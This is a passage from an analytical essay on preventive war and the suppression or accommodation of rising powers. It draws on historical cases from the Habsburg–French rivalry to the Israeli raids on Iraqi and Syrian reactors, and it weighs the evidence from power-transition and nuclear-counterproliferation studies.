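A hegemon that wins a preventive war is safer only while its challenger stays weak. Organski and Kugler (1977), in *The Costs of Major Wars*, studied this using 32 cases of countries affected by major wars. They used each country's prewar growth to project how its economy would have developed in peace, then compared the projection with what happened.

The winners and the neutral countries ended up close to their projected paths. The losers fell far below theirs at first but caught up after 15 to 20 years. Organski and Kugler named this recovery the phoenix factor.

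A country takes longer to return to its expected growth path than to regain its pre-war output. Suppose an economy of size 100 would have grown by 3 per cent a year, but a war reduces it to 60. If it then grows by about 5.7 per cent a year, it returns to 100 after a little over nine years, when it would have been about 131 without the war. It takes about twenty years to catch up with its expected path, at about 181.

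Growth this fast is possible because bombs destroy factories and railways more thoroughly than they destroy skills, organisation and the ability to govern. A country that keeps these can rebuild with newer equipment. Foreign aid does not fully explain the recoveries after 1945, since Britain and France each received more from the Marshall Plan than West Germany did.

A later study, *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict*, examined the most severe international and civil wars after 1920. All the countries made up their population losses. The most developed also recovered economically within a generation, but less developed ones regained only part of their earlier performance, and the least developed fell into lasting poverty. War may therefore weaken a poor country for a long time but an advanced one only temporarily, and a hegemon has most reason to fear an advanced rival.

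If both sides return to their expected paths, their relative power after twenty years is about what it would have been without the war. A challenger that would have overtaken the hegemon in ten years might instead overtake it in twenty. This undermines the bargaining models' assumption that the winner takes the whole prize and keeps it. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the first twenty years account for about 45 per cent of the value of a permanent benefit. At 1 per cent, they account for only 18 per cent. Patience makes preventive war more attractive if victory is permanent, but a patient hegemon gains little if the effects of victory fade within twenty years.

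A defeated power can recover economically without becoming a threat again. Germany recovered from its defeat in 1918 and challenged its former enemies again about twenty years later. After 1945 West Germany and Japan recovered just as strongly but became American allies. The victors had occupied both countries, replaced their governments and given them a place in the new order. A hegemon may therefore be able to make a victory last, but it does so by controlling or satisfying the loser after the war.

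The finding itself also calls for caution. The cases come from a few major wars, and many countries that had not lost also grew quickly after 1945, so the losers' recoveries were not independent events. The projections depend on the choice of pre-war years, since a slump in those years makes the expected path easier to reach. The method is hard to apply to a state that breaks up because of the war, as Austria-Hungary did in 1918. A hegemon willing to break up its rival might delay recovery for much longer than two decades.

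### What the measures of power miss

Nearly all of these tests depend on a measure of national power, and the common measures can give different answers about which state is ahead. Total output, usually gross domestic product (GDP), exaggerates the strength of large, poor countries because their people consume most of what they produce. For example, a country with a billion people who each produce $3,000 a year and need $2,000 to live has an output of $3 trillion but only $1 trillion to spare. A country with 100 million people who each produce $20,000 and have the same needs has an output of $2 trillion and $1.8 trillion to spare. The second country can therefore afford a larger army despite its smaller economy.

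The standard alternative is the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a state's shares of the world's total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military personnel and military spending. The index gives a lot of weight to people and heavy industry. In 2007 it placed China well ahead of the United States, although the American economy was about four times as large at market exchange rates.

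Lebow and Benjamin Valentino made a third measure of power by multiplying output by population. By this measure, Russia was the leading power from the early 1700s until the United States passed it in 1895. Contemporaries saw France as the leading power until 1815, Britain for much of the following century, and the United States only from the end of the First World War. Lebow attributes the difference between the measure and these perceptions partly to how much states chose to spend on their armies. Frederick the Great, for example, spent about three-quarters of Prussia's revenue on his.

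If Russia was the leading power throughout the nineteenth century, Germany did not overtake the leading power when it passed Britain. Researchers can rely less on any single measure of power by repeating a test with several. Fogg cites work by Indra de Soysa, John Oneal and Yong-Hee Park that supported power transition theory with both GDP and the capability index. But getting the same result with two measures doesn't show that political leaders ranked the powers as either measure does, and the motive for preventive war depends on what those leaders believed.

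### Few wars and many possible explanations for peace

Wars between great powers are rare. *Escalation to world war* (Houweling and Siccama, 1992) cites a count of 119 wars between 1495 and 1975 that involved at least one great power. Only 64 had a great power on each side, and very few of those became world wars. Researchers get much larger samples by treating each pair of states in each year as an observation, but this adds less information than the sample size suggests. Two states of nearly equal power that stay at peace for twenty years provide twenty observations of one relationship, and a single world war can put dozens of pairs at war for the same reasons.

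Peace between two states at parity is also hard to interpret. They may avoid war because the weaker one is satisfied, the stronger one has made concessions, or both fear the consequences of fighting. Organski believed that nuclear weapons did not deter war. The long peace among nuclear-armed great powers gives some reason to doubt this, though American preponderance may explain part of that peace.

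Similar problems would remain even if researchers added a measure of suppression, because hegemons do not choose at random which challengers to suppress. Suppose that, if left alone, 50 challengers would each have a 60 per cent chance of fighting the hegemon and another 50 would each have a 10 per cent chance. If the hegemon suppressed only the more dangerous group and halved that group's risk, there would be on average 15 wars with the suppressed challengers and 5 with the others. Suppression would seem to triple the risk of war, although it had prevented 15 wars.

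The opposite bias is also possible. If hegemons mostly suppress states too weak to fight back, suppression will look safer than it would be against a serious rival. To correct for such biases, researchers would need to know how dangerous each challenger seemed before the hegemon acted and what alternatives the hegemon considered. Historical comparisons such as Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent's study of declining powers can provide some of this information, though for far fewer cases.

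## Historical comparisons of rising and declining powers

The two best-known collections of historical cases seem to contradict each other. The *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, by Graham Allison's team at Harvard's Belfer Center, lists 16 rivalries since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. *Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent 2011) covers 18 cases since 1870 in which one great power fell behind another, and war broke out close to when the ranking changed in at most four.

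### Why the two counts differ

The two teams chose different kinds of case and looked for war over different lengths of time.

| | Allison's team | MacDonald and Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Since the late 1400s | Since 1870 |
| What makes a case | Historians describe a rising power that could displace a ruling one | A great power loses a place in the ranking by economic output for at least five years |
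| What counts as war | Fighting that kills at least 1,000 people a year, at any point in the rivalry | War close to the moment of overtaking |
| Cases with war | 12 of 16 (75%) | 1 to 4 of 18 (6–22%) |

Some of Allison's rivalries lasted for generations. He counts the four wars that France and Britain fought between 1689 and 1763 as one case, and the wars between the Habsburgs and the Ottomans lasted from 1526 to 1699. If two rivals have a 2 per cent chance of going to war in any year, the chance of at least one war is about 10 per cent over five years and 78 per cent over 75. Two teams studying equally dangerous rivalries could therefore report figures this far apart because they used different lengths of time.

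The difference in period matters less. Five of Allison's eight cases from 1870 or later ended in war, compared with seven of the eight earlier ones.

According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, Allison's team took its cases from standard histories and used one of them, *The New Cambridge Modern History*, to settle disagreements. The team looked for every case since 1500 and argued that a complete set avoids selection bias. That is true only if historians notice peaceful shifts in power as readily as violent ones. Suppose there had been 40 shifts, 12 of which led to war. If the histories treated all 12 as major rivalries but only 4 of the 28 peaceful shifts, a researcher would find war in 75 per cent of the cases, although the true figure was 30 per cent.

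MacDonald and Parent avoid this problem, because a ranking by economic output does not depend on whether anyone fought. But their rule also counts changes in rank that few countries would fight over. A reviewer in Defense One's *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline* doubted that Germany cares much whether it has the third- or the fifth-largest economy. Losing first place matters more, because the state that holds it can set the rules. The low rate of war in their study is therefore more reassuring about great powers in general than about hegemons.

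A team at New York University repeated the Harvard study, objecting that Allison's project never formally defined "rising" and "ruling" and that studying war alone misses the hostility and economic conflict that often come first. The team found 21 cases and set aside three that it considered dynastic or religious. War followed in 12 of the remaining 18 (67 per cent). When the team removed similar cases from the Harvard list, war followed in 10 of 14 (71 per cent). Since both teams were looking for the same kind of rivalry, they may have overlooked the same peaceful shifts. Both lists include only two cases since the Second World War, neither of which led to direct war. The NYU team suggests that nuclear weapons and economic interdependence have changed how such rivalries develop, but two cases are too few to settle this.

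Lynch and Hoffman (2020) surveyed many of the major studies of great-power transitions since 1500 and concluded that the vast majority of transitions involved a direct clash. Such studies cover many of the same wars, so they support Allison's count less than the same number of independent studies would.

Jack Levy raised a further problem in his review of Steve Chan's book for *Roundtable XII-2* (2020), by DiCicco, Chong and colleagues. Studies of power transitions often mix contests for a region with contests for world leadership, though the two may work differently. France and Prussia fought over Europe in 1870, and Russia and Japan over north-east Asia in 1904, but none of the four was trying to replace the order that Britain led. Levy adds that great powers have usually joined forces against a state that came close to dominating Europe, but have rarely done so against the leading power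 at sea.

A count of wars also reveals little about suppression, because it does not distinguish a hegemon that attacks from one that comes under attack. In several of Allison's cases the rising power struck first. England declared war on the Dutch in 1652, and Japan attacked the Russian fleet in 1904 and the American one in 1941, the second time after an American embargo. By the Belfer Center's own accounts, ruling powers fought to reverse or prevent a rival's rise in at least three cases:

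- **France against the Habsburgs.** From 1521 Francis I encouraged his allies to invade Habsburg lands. The Habsburgs captured him in 1525, and the long struggle that followed ended with their supremacy in Europe.
- **Britain and France against Russia.** Their victory in the Crimean War of 1853–1856 exposed Russia's weakness and kept the Ottoman Empire, which Russia had hoped to dominate, alive for another 65 years.
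- **France against Prussia.** In 1870 France declared war, partly to stop Prussia before it grew stronger. Bismarck, the Prussian leader, had deliberately provoked it. The independent south German states saw France as the aggressor and joined Prussia, which created the united Germany that France had feared.

Three cases can't provide a success rate, but two of these wars left the rising power stronger than before.

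### What declining powers usually do

*Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a Belfer Center policy brief by MacDonald and Parent, reports that declining powers retrenched in 11 to 15 of the 18 cases, and that the faster they fell, the more they cut back. They were 26 per cent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state and 25 per cent less likely to be involved in one. Over five years, they reduced their military personnel by 0.8 per cent, while other great powers added 2.1 per cent. Their military spending grew by 2.2 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent for other great powers. States in steep decline also signed about twice as many new alliance agreements as the average great power, 3.6 compared with 1.75.

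Declining states start fewer disputes than other states. This counts against theories in which decline drives states to attack, because declining states should start more disputes if fear of decline usually led to preventive war. Preventive war could still be a rare response to decline that does enormous damage when it happens.

The evidence that retrenchment works is weaker. Six of the 15 retrenching states regained their former rank, compared with none of the three that failed to retrench. But if retrenchment made no difference to recovery, all six recoveries would still be among the retrenching states about 27 per cent of the time. A state with good prospects of recovery may also find it easier to cut back for a few years.

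The cases are not very diverse. MacDonald and Parent's 2018 book, *Twilight of the Titans*, reduced the set to 16, and Defense One's reviewer points out that Britain is the declining power in six of these and Germany the rising power in eight. Britain may have been good at managing decline, in which case its peaceful record is poor evidence about what other declining powers would do.

Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, objects to MacDonald and Parent's use of economic output alone to measure decline. By that measure, neither the United States nor Communist China has ever declined, although Americans have debated their own decline many times and China's economy collapsed during the Great Leap Forward of 1958–1962. China became more aggressive in those years, breaking with the Soviet Union and attacking India. After the upheaval of the Cultural Revolution, it instead sought better relations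 with the United States. Zelikow would rather list the times when governments believed they were declining. He expects such a list to contain even more examples of sensible retrenchment, so he still accepts MacDonald and Parent's conclusion.

But leaders start preventive wars because they expect their country to decline, and a ranking by output does not measure that expectation. Zelikow notes that the set of cases therefore omits the most famous one, Germany's fear of falling behind before 1914.

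### Britain gives way to the United States

In 1895 the United States intervened in a border dispute between Venezuela and the neighbouring British colony. Fear of war caused panic on the New York Stock Exchange, and the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, warned his finance minister that war with America in the near future was more than a possibility. Over the next eight years, Britain repeatedly gave way, on issues including the border between Alaska and Canada, fishing rights and control of the future Panama Canal. The Belfer Center cites the historian Anne Orde, who judged that by the end of 1903 Britain had accepted American supremacy from Venezuela to Alaska and received nothing in return.

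Britain also stopped treating the American navy as a threat. It required its battle fleet to match the next two largest combined, but the Admiralty quietly left the United States out of the calculation. American naval tonnage then nearly tripled between 1900 and 1910. In 1904 the head of the Royal Navy told his minister that Britain would certainly be overwhelmingly defeated in a war with the United States, so preparing for such a war was "an utter waste of time".

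Britain had dangerous rivals closer to home and no potential allies in the Western Hemisphere against the United States. The concessions it made also did not threaten its security. American control of a canal in Panama reduced British influence in the Caribbean but did not make Britain easier to invade. Britain benefited from this policy of concession after 1914, when American loans and supplies, and later troops, helped it defeat Germany.

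Power transition theorists argue that the outcome was peaceful because the United States accepted the liberal order that Britain led and wanted only a larger share of its benefits. According to a summary in Levy's review for DiCicco and colleagues, they point to the two countries' similar institutions, America's distance from European politics, and the profits that British investors made in the United States. This is plausible, but the same institutions and investments had not prevented serious crises. In 1861 the two countries nearly fought after an American warship stopped a British steamer, the *Trent*, and seized two Confederate envoys. Levy notes that by 1895 Germany had become the greater threat to Britain, which may explain the timing better than American satisfaction does.

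### Germany's fear of Russia

Germany also had a rising neighbour before 1914 but responded very differently. After losing a war to Japan in 1905 and going through a revolution, Russia retrenched with great success. It scaled back its ambitions in East Asia, settled its old rivalry with Britain and strengthened its alliance with France. Zelikow writes that Russia's economy became the fourth largest in the world, with a national income almost equal to Britain's. Russia then began a military build-up due to finish in 1917.

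This build-up threatened to ruin Germany's plan for a war on two fronts. The German army intended to defeat France quickly and then turn east, which would work only if Russia took about six weeks to mobilise. New Russian railways, which France had helped pay for, were cutting that time to two weeks. According to the Belfer Center, observers also expected the Russian army to be three times the size of Germany's by 1917. German leaders therefore had something close to a deadline, unlike the British, who had watched the United States grow for decades.

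Allison's team lists the First World War mainly as a contest between Britain and a rising Germany, with Russia as a second rivalry. Levy reverses this emphasis in his review for DiCicco and colleagues. The Anglo-German naval race was largely over by 1912, and relations had improved. Germany's leaders worried mainly about Russia, but only because it was allied with France, and they did not expect to fight Russia without also fighting France.

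It is harder to say how far this fear of Russia caused the war. In early July 1914, after a Bosnian Serb murdered the heir to the Austrian throne, Germany promised to support its ally Austria-Hungary against Serbia. On 7 July the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, talked to his aide about Russia's fast-growing military power and Austria's increasing weakness. Zelikow believes Bethmann was then trying to prop up an ally, not planning a preventive war. The Belfer Center puts more weight on the many German leaders who wanted to fight while they could still win. Both accounts could be right. German leaders may have hoped Austria would win without a wider war, but fear of Russia made them more willing to risk one.

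Russia's ministers felt they had backed down in one Balkan crisis after another since 1908, and with a stronger army they were less willing to do so again. Retrenchment had worked so well that it alarmed Russia's neighbours and made its own leaders bolder, a danger that a simple count of recoveries does not capture.

Germany could safely concede little to Russia because their dispute was about the Balkans, where any concession would have weakened Germany's only dependable ally. The two empires also shared a long border, so Russian troops would threaten Germany whatever the Russian government promised, whereas an ocean separated Britain from the United States.

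Germany defeated Russia, the rival it feared. Russia collapsed into revolution in 1917 and left the war a few months later on German terms. But Germany lost the wider war to France, Britain and the United States.

### Which rising powers leading states accept

In his dissertation, *Leading Nations and Local Conflicts* (Montgomery 2011), the political scientist Evan Braden Montgomery argues that a leading state accommodates a rising regional power that seems likely to bring about the regional order the leading state prefers, and opposes one that seems likely to upset it. For example, a leading state that wants to keep another great power out of a region may welcome a strong local state that can do so. If it wants to prevent any one country from controlling the region's resources, it will prefer several states of similar strength.

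Britain's alliance with Japan in 1902 shows how uncertain judgements about rising powers are. Japan had just defeated China, an informal British partner, and wanted to expand further. According to Montgomery (2016), in a note on his book *In the Hegemon's Shadow*, British leaders feared that Japan might start a war with Russia over Korea, where Britain had few interests. But China was now too weak to hold Russia back, so they chose Japan to replace it. The alliance served Britain well for about twenty years, but in 1942 Japan captured the British base at Singapore.

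Paul, in *The accommodation of rising powers in world politics*, distinguishes several degrees of accommodation. Britain accommodated the United States fully, by accepting it as a leading power with its own sphere of influence. Partial accommodation covers only some areas. After 1945, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union shared power in the United Nations and tolerated each other's spheres of influence but kept their economies apart. A hegemon can also accept a state's primacy only within that state's own region, or offer it mostly symbolic recognition, as Paul thinks the United States has offered India since 2005. Most of the policies Paul describes therefore fall between suppression and full partnership.

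Paul considers peaceful accommodation rare and reviews two lists of conditions for it. Charles Kupchan thinks the two powers must restrain themselves until each sees the other as benign, agree on the outlines of a new order, and make that order legitimate. Stephen Rock expects peace when two states use their power in different places, have different economic activities, and have similar societies.

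The Anglo-American case only partly fits Rock's conditions. The two countries had similar societies and different spheres of influence, but they also competed as industrial powers. Britain's agreements with Japan and tsarist Russia, and America's opening to Communist China in the 1970s, show that governments with little in common can reach a settlement. Similar societies may matter more for lasting friendship than for avoiding war.

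Paul's definition makes it hard to test whether accommodation works. He counts a rising power as accommodated only if it is content with its new share, and he excludes cases in which competition leads to war, so accommodation succeeds by definition. To test the policy fairly, researchers would have to select cases by what the dominant power offered and then see what the rising power did. Those cases would include the concessions to Hitler.

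### The appeasement of Hitler

The victors of the First World War began by suppressing Germany. The Treaty of Versailles limited its army to 100,000 men, banned tanks and military aircraft, and took away 13 per cent of its European territory. But it left Germany united, with much of its economic potential intact. Paul treats Germany in this period as a case of non-accommodation, although it joined the League of Nations in 1926.

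When Hitler took power in 1933, Britain and France together spent twice as much on defence as Germany. Four years later, Germany spent twice as much as the two combined. The Belfer Center reports that German factories built 368 military aircraft in 1933 and 5,235 in 1938, more than Britain and France built together. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, believed that Hitler wanted to correct the injustices of Versailles. At Munich in September 1938, Chamberlain accepted Germany's annexation of the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Hitler occupied Prague in March 1939 and invaded Poland that September, and Britain and France then declared war.

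Hitler wanted all of central Europe, and Russia as far as the Volga, which was far more than Britain and France were prepared to concede. The United States had demanded primacy in a region that Britain could leave without much danger to itself, whereas each German gain made Germany more dangerous to Britain.

Those who favour suppression can argue that Britain and France should have stopped German rearmament before about 1936, when they were still much stronger. This is the best historical case for early preventive action, because the later war was so terrible and the earlier one would probably have been much smaller. The case depends on knowing what Hitler wanted, though. A more moderate German leader might also have demanded equal armaments and the return of German-speaking areas, and a preventive war against such a leader would have been a serious mistake.

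The Treaty of Versailles is also an awkward precedent for suppression. It restrained German power for about fifteen years, but its limits depended on the victors' willingness to enforce them, and almost all Germans resented its terms. The victors were harsh while Germany was weak and democratic, and made their largest concessions once it was strong and under Hitler. These years are therefore evidence against both suppression that nobody will enforce and concessions to an aggressor.

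Delay helps a threatened state only if it makes better use of the time than its rival does. Some historians defend the 1938 Munich agreement as a way to gain time, and in the following year Britain built modern fighters and radar stations that it badly needed in 1940. But Germany was also rearming, and its army grew from 39 divisions in 1936 to 103 in 1939.

### How rising states treat the powers they overtake

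A hegemon that gives way must also consider what the rising state will do once it is ahead. Shifrinson (2018), in *Rising States, Declining States, and the Future of U.S.-Chinese Relations*, argues that rising states often support a declining power instead of preying on it, mainly when they need help against another great power and the declining state can provide it. The declining state is more useful if it is well located, has some chance of recovery, and has domestic political groups that favour cooperation.

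In Shifrinson's theory, a declining state's military strength affects how far a rising state goes in weakening or supporting it. If the rising state has no use for the declining state, strong armed forces discourage an all-out attempt to push the declining state out of the great powers. If the rising state wants the declining state's help, strong forces can lead it to offer less support. In 1945–1946, the United States bargained hard over a loan to Britain and refused a formal alliance because Britain still seemed able to look after itself. After British military power collapsed in early 1947, the United States offered much more, first through the Marshall Plan and then through NATO.

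The Soviet Union's decline went differently. During the 1980s the United States challenged it cautiously because the Soviet army was still strong. Once the revolutions of 1989 had weakened the Soviet position in eastern Europe, the Americans brought a united Germany into NATO and extended their influence eastwards. In *Partnership or Predation?*, Shifrinson (2020) argues that usefulness and military strength explain the treatment of both declining powers better than trade or ideology does.

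Larson, in *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*, doubts Shifrinson's claim that Stalin supported Britain after 1945, because the Soviet Union demanded a share of Italy's colonies and a base near the Turkish Straits, both of which would have weakened Britain in the Mediterranean. She also cites an account by former American officials Philip Zelikow and Condoleezza Rice suggesting that President George H. W. Bush was trying to build a broader European community, not to bring the Soviet Union down. Even with the archives open, scholars can't always tell whether a rising state meant to harm a declining one, and a hegemon must judge its rival's intentions with much less information.

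If Shifrinson is right, a hegemon can accommodate a challenger more safely when the challenger has other enemies. If there were only two great powers, the challenger would gain little from keeping the hegemon strong. Even if the challenger defeated the hegemon, its victory might not last. Larson, introducing a discussion of Shifrinson's book, recounts Jeffrey Taliaferro's argument that Russia's later interference in Ukraine and in Western politics grew partly out of resentment at how the Cold War ended.

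### Choice or weakness

Salisbury wished that Britain had intervened in the American Civil War of 1861–1865, which he thought could have reduced American power "to manageable proportions." Britain had the world's strongest navy and could have tried to break the Union's blockade of the South. It stayed neutral, so its failure to divide the United States was partly a choice, though few British leaders may have been considering what the balance of power would be in 1900. Intervention might not have worked, because an independent South would have left the North with most of the country's industry.

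By 1904 the Admiralty believed that Britain would lose a war with the United States, and preventive war was no longer an option. By then Britain was accommodating the United States largely out of weakness, but weakness did not dictate the policy. Germany's leaders in 1914 also expected to be too weak to win a later war, and they took the risk of fighting at once. Britain could have refused each American demand until the last moment and made an enemy of the United States. Instead it conceded early and on friendly terms, which made the later alliance easier.

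In each of Allison's four peaceful cases, something besides the ruling power's goodwill favoured peace. In 1494 Portugal and Spain signed a treaty, mediated by the pope, that divided the lands they were discovering. The Belfer Center argues that neither king wanted to risk excommunication, so the pope helped to enforce an agreement they might otherwise have broken. Britain in the 1890s had more urgent enemies than the United States. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons. When Germany gained influence relative to Britain and France after the Cold War, all three relied on American protection.

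America's opening to China in the 1970s is a better example of accommodation from strength, because China was poor and far weaker. But the United States still wanted China's help against the Soviet Union. The most common motive in these cases is the need for help against a third power, and a hegemon with only one serious rival would not have that need.

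## Attempts to deny rivals a decisive technology

A hegemon that has nothing acceptable to offer its only serious rival, but wants to avoid a war for first place, can try to deny the rival one decisive technology. Governments have attempted this with secrecy, trade controls, sabotage and bombs. Some hoped to stop the rival from ever getting the technology, while others would have settled for delay. A delay gives the hegemon time to build defences or negotiate, and the rival's government may change in the meantime.

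### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949, while its main rival, the Soviet Union, was working to build them. The United States relied first on secrecy. Congress passed a law in 1946 that stopped officials from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped develop the bomb during the war. The government also tried to buy up uranium ore around the world. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet test, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb the next month. Spies had given it the design of an American bomb, and its miners had found more ore than Groves expected.

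The United States also offered to share control. In 1946 it proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear work, after which the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first, so the two sides faced another commitment problem.

Some American officers favoured attacking first. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, presented a first strike as self-defence, arguing that an enemy committed an act of war as soon as it built a force intended to destroy the United States. A board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini reached a similar conclusion in December 1947. It thought only offensive measures would be generally effective against a surprise attack, and wanted American forces ready to strike before an enemy could do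 serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that President Truman should consider the change.

Truman never adopted preventive war as policy. In 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, declared in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Shortly afterward, Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview, and the head of the Air Force removed him from his post. Time's *Background For War* noted that Americans went on talking about preventive war even after Truman had silenced his officials. The Soviet Union already had the bomb by then, so the most public calls for such a war came after the American monopoly had ended.

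The monopoly had offered less of an opportunity than it might seem. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. The Harmon Report, a 1949 military study cited by Gentile, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry. It judged that the attacks were unlikely to break the population's will and might even unite people behind their government. The monopoly also did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948, an example that the political scientist Paul Avey uses in his work on nuclear monopolies.

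*NSC 68*, a National Security Council policy paper of April 1950, set out the official case against attacking the Soviet Union. Truman's advisers expected the Soviet army to survive an atomic attack and overrun most of Europe and Asia. They thought the long war that followed would ruin the allies the United States wanted to protect. They also thought a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" at home and would make it hard to build a satisfactory international order afterwards. They would accept only a preemptive attack, made when a Soviet attack was already under way or about to begin. They recommended a rapid build-up of American and allied strength instead.

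Historians disagree about how tempting preventive war was. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing "except peace", but Gentile thinks the memoirs make American policy in these years look more like deterrence than it was. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, the historian Marc Trachtenberg holds that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars had believed. Still, the United States let its main rival acquire the most powerful weapon of the age, and the two never fought each other directly. This is evidence against the claim that a hegemon must suppress such a rival to survive, although restraint carried serious risk, since the two countries came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

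### The debate over China's bomb

American leaders faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when China, a much weaker country, was nearing its first nuclear bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reports that President Kennedy talked about sending an unmarked aircraft to destroy the Chinese plants, and that officials began contingency planning for air attacks. Kennedy also hoped for Soviet help, because China had fallen out with Moscow, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rebuffed him.

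In 1963 Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, studied the likely effects of a Chinese nuclear bomb and concluded that it would not alter the balance of power in Asia. Because the United States could hit China but was out of range of Chinese weapons, he thought China's leaders would probably stay cautious and use the bomb to deter an attack. This reasoning depended on the United States being much stronger than China, and a dominant power only slightly stronger than its rival could not have dismissed the danger so easily.

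The following April, the same planner compared four ways of striking. An American air raid would take too many flights to destroy the targets completely. Taiwan's air force was too weak to carry out the strike, and the United States had no suitable agents in China. A parachute drop of about 100 Taiwanese saboteurs could do great damage but would not destroy a site completely.

Even a successful strike would delay China by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. But a strike would also remove an immediate reason for India, and possibly Japan, to build nuclear weapons. The planner judged that the threat did not justify the risks of a strike. George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than China.

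Forecasts of Chinese behaviour varied widely. In a study collected by Burr (2014) in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, expected China to remain cautious. In October 1964 a Pentagon office warned that by 1980 a serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans.

President Lyndon Johnson decided against a strike. He faced an election, wanted to keep China out of the Vietnam War and had no Soviet support. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, and the test showed that American analysts had misjudged the program. A bomb can use either plutonium, which reactors produce, or uranium enriched in the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The analysts had expected plutonium, but the Chinese used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that the analysts did not think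 had been running long enough to produce it. The State Department planner had thought that saboteurs might be able to destroy another site, at Baotou, but a raid there alone would have missed the source of the first bomb's uranium.

The United States then tried to slow the programme with trade controls, but China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, less than three years after its first test. Burr and Richelson think an attack would have done far more harm than good. China did not turn on its neighbours as Kennedy had feared, and its relations with the United States improved in the 1970s. However, the advocates of a strike were right that restraint risked further proliferation. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan followed India. Delaying China's programme by four or five years might not have prevented this, but a hegemon that tolerates one new nuclear power may soon face others.

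### When states attack nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected all the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. The American debate over China is one of many such cases. Three things made this more likely: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target, and divergent foreign policy interests. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation seemed to make little difference.

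This last finding seems to conflict with what leaders said about particular cases. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, reports that Indian leaders gave up a raid on Pakistan partly because they feared condemnation, and that American leaders held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences. The two results may be compatible if fear of a rival's bomb leads a government to consider an attack, but the expected drawbacks of attacking matter more in the final decision.

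Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941, most of them during wars. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) lists only two in peacetime as of early 2012, both by Israel. That count leaves out the missile strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, between the two American wars there. The table lists the main targets in Fuhrmann's survey that did not yet have an arsenal, with the entry for Iran updated.

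| Target | Attacked, or considered, by | Attacked? | Built nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (plant in Norway), 1942–1944 | Britain and its allies | Yes | No |
| China, early 1960s | United States | No | Yes |
| Israel, 1967 | Egypt | No | Yes |
| South Africa, 1970s | Soviet Union | No | Yes, but later gave them up |
| Iraq, 1980–1998 | Iran, Israel, United States, Britain | Yes | No |
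| Pakistan, 1980s | India | No | Yes |
| India, 1984 | Pakistan | No | Yes |
| Iran, 1980s and 2025–2026 | Iraq, then Israel and the United States | Yes | None known |
| North Korea, 1991–1994 | South Korea, United States | No | Yes |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel | Yes | No |

None of the four countries that were attacked is known to have built a bomb, and all six of the others did. This is weaker evidence for suppression than it first appears. Germany and Iraq also lost wars, after which foreign armies or inspectors dismantled their programmes, and Syria fell into civil war four years after the Israeli raid. Attackers also prefer easy targets. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main facility and were not close to a bomb, so their programmes might have failed anyway.

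The table also shows that hegemons have rarely done this to a serious rival. The United States considered striking the Soviet Union and China, but in peacetime it has attacked only much weaker states. This fits Monteiro's account of a superpower that fights weak states to stop them from getting a deterrent.

### Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that the raid also made France unwilling to keep helping Iraq's nuclear programme. Supporters of the raid argue that without it Iraq would have had a source of plutonium by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

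Critics reply that Osiraq was a poor place to make a bomb in secret, because French technicians worked there and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected it. After the 1981 raid, Iraq began a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium. American aircraft bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in the 1991 Gulf War but missed some that the United States did not know about. Inspectors found and dismantled the programme only after Iraq's defeat. The raid may therefore have blocked one way of making a bomb but led Iraq to pursue another more intensely. Nobody can say with confidence whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought one closer.

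Israel's 2007 raid on Syria had a clearer result. Syria was building a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help, and the Israeli prime minister asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush expected the raid to be easy but refused because he thought that bombing a sovereign country without warning or a public justification would cause a severe backlash. Israel then destroyed the reactor on its own. Syria bulldozed the remains and did not retaliate, and few governments protested. The Islamic State group later held the surrounding area for several years during the civil war, which has made the raid look wiser. But conditions were unusually good for an attacker, because Syria depended on foreign help and had put its main effort into a single unfinished building whose location Israel knew.

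### The invasion of Iraq

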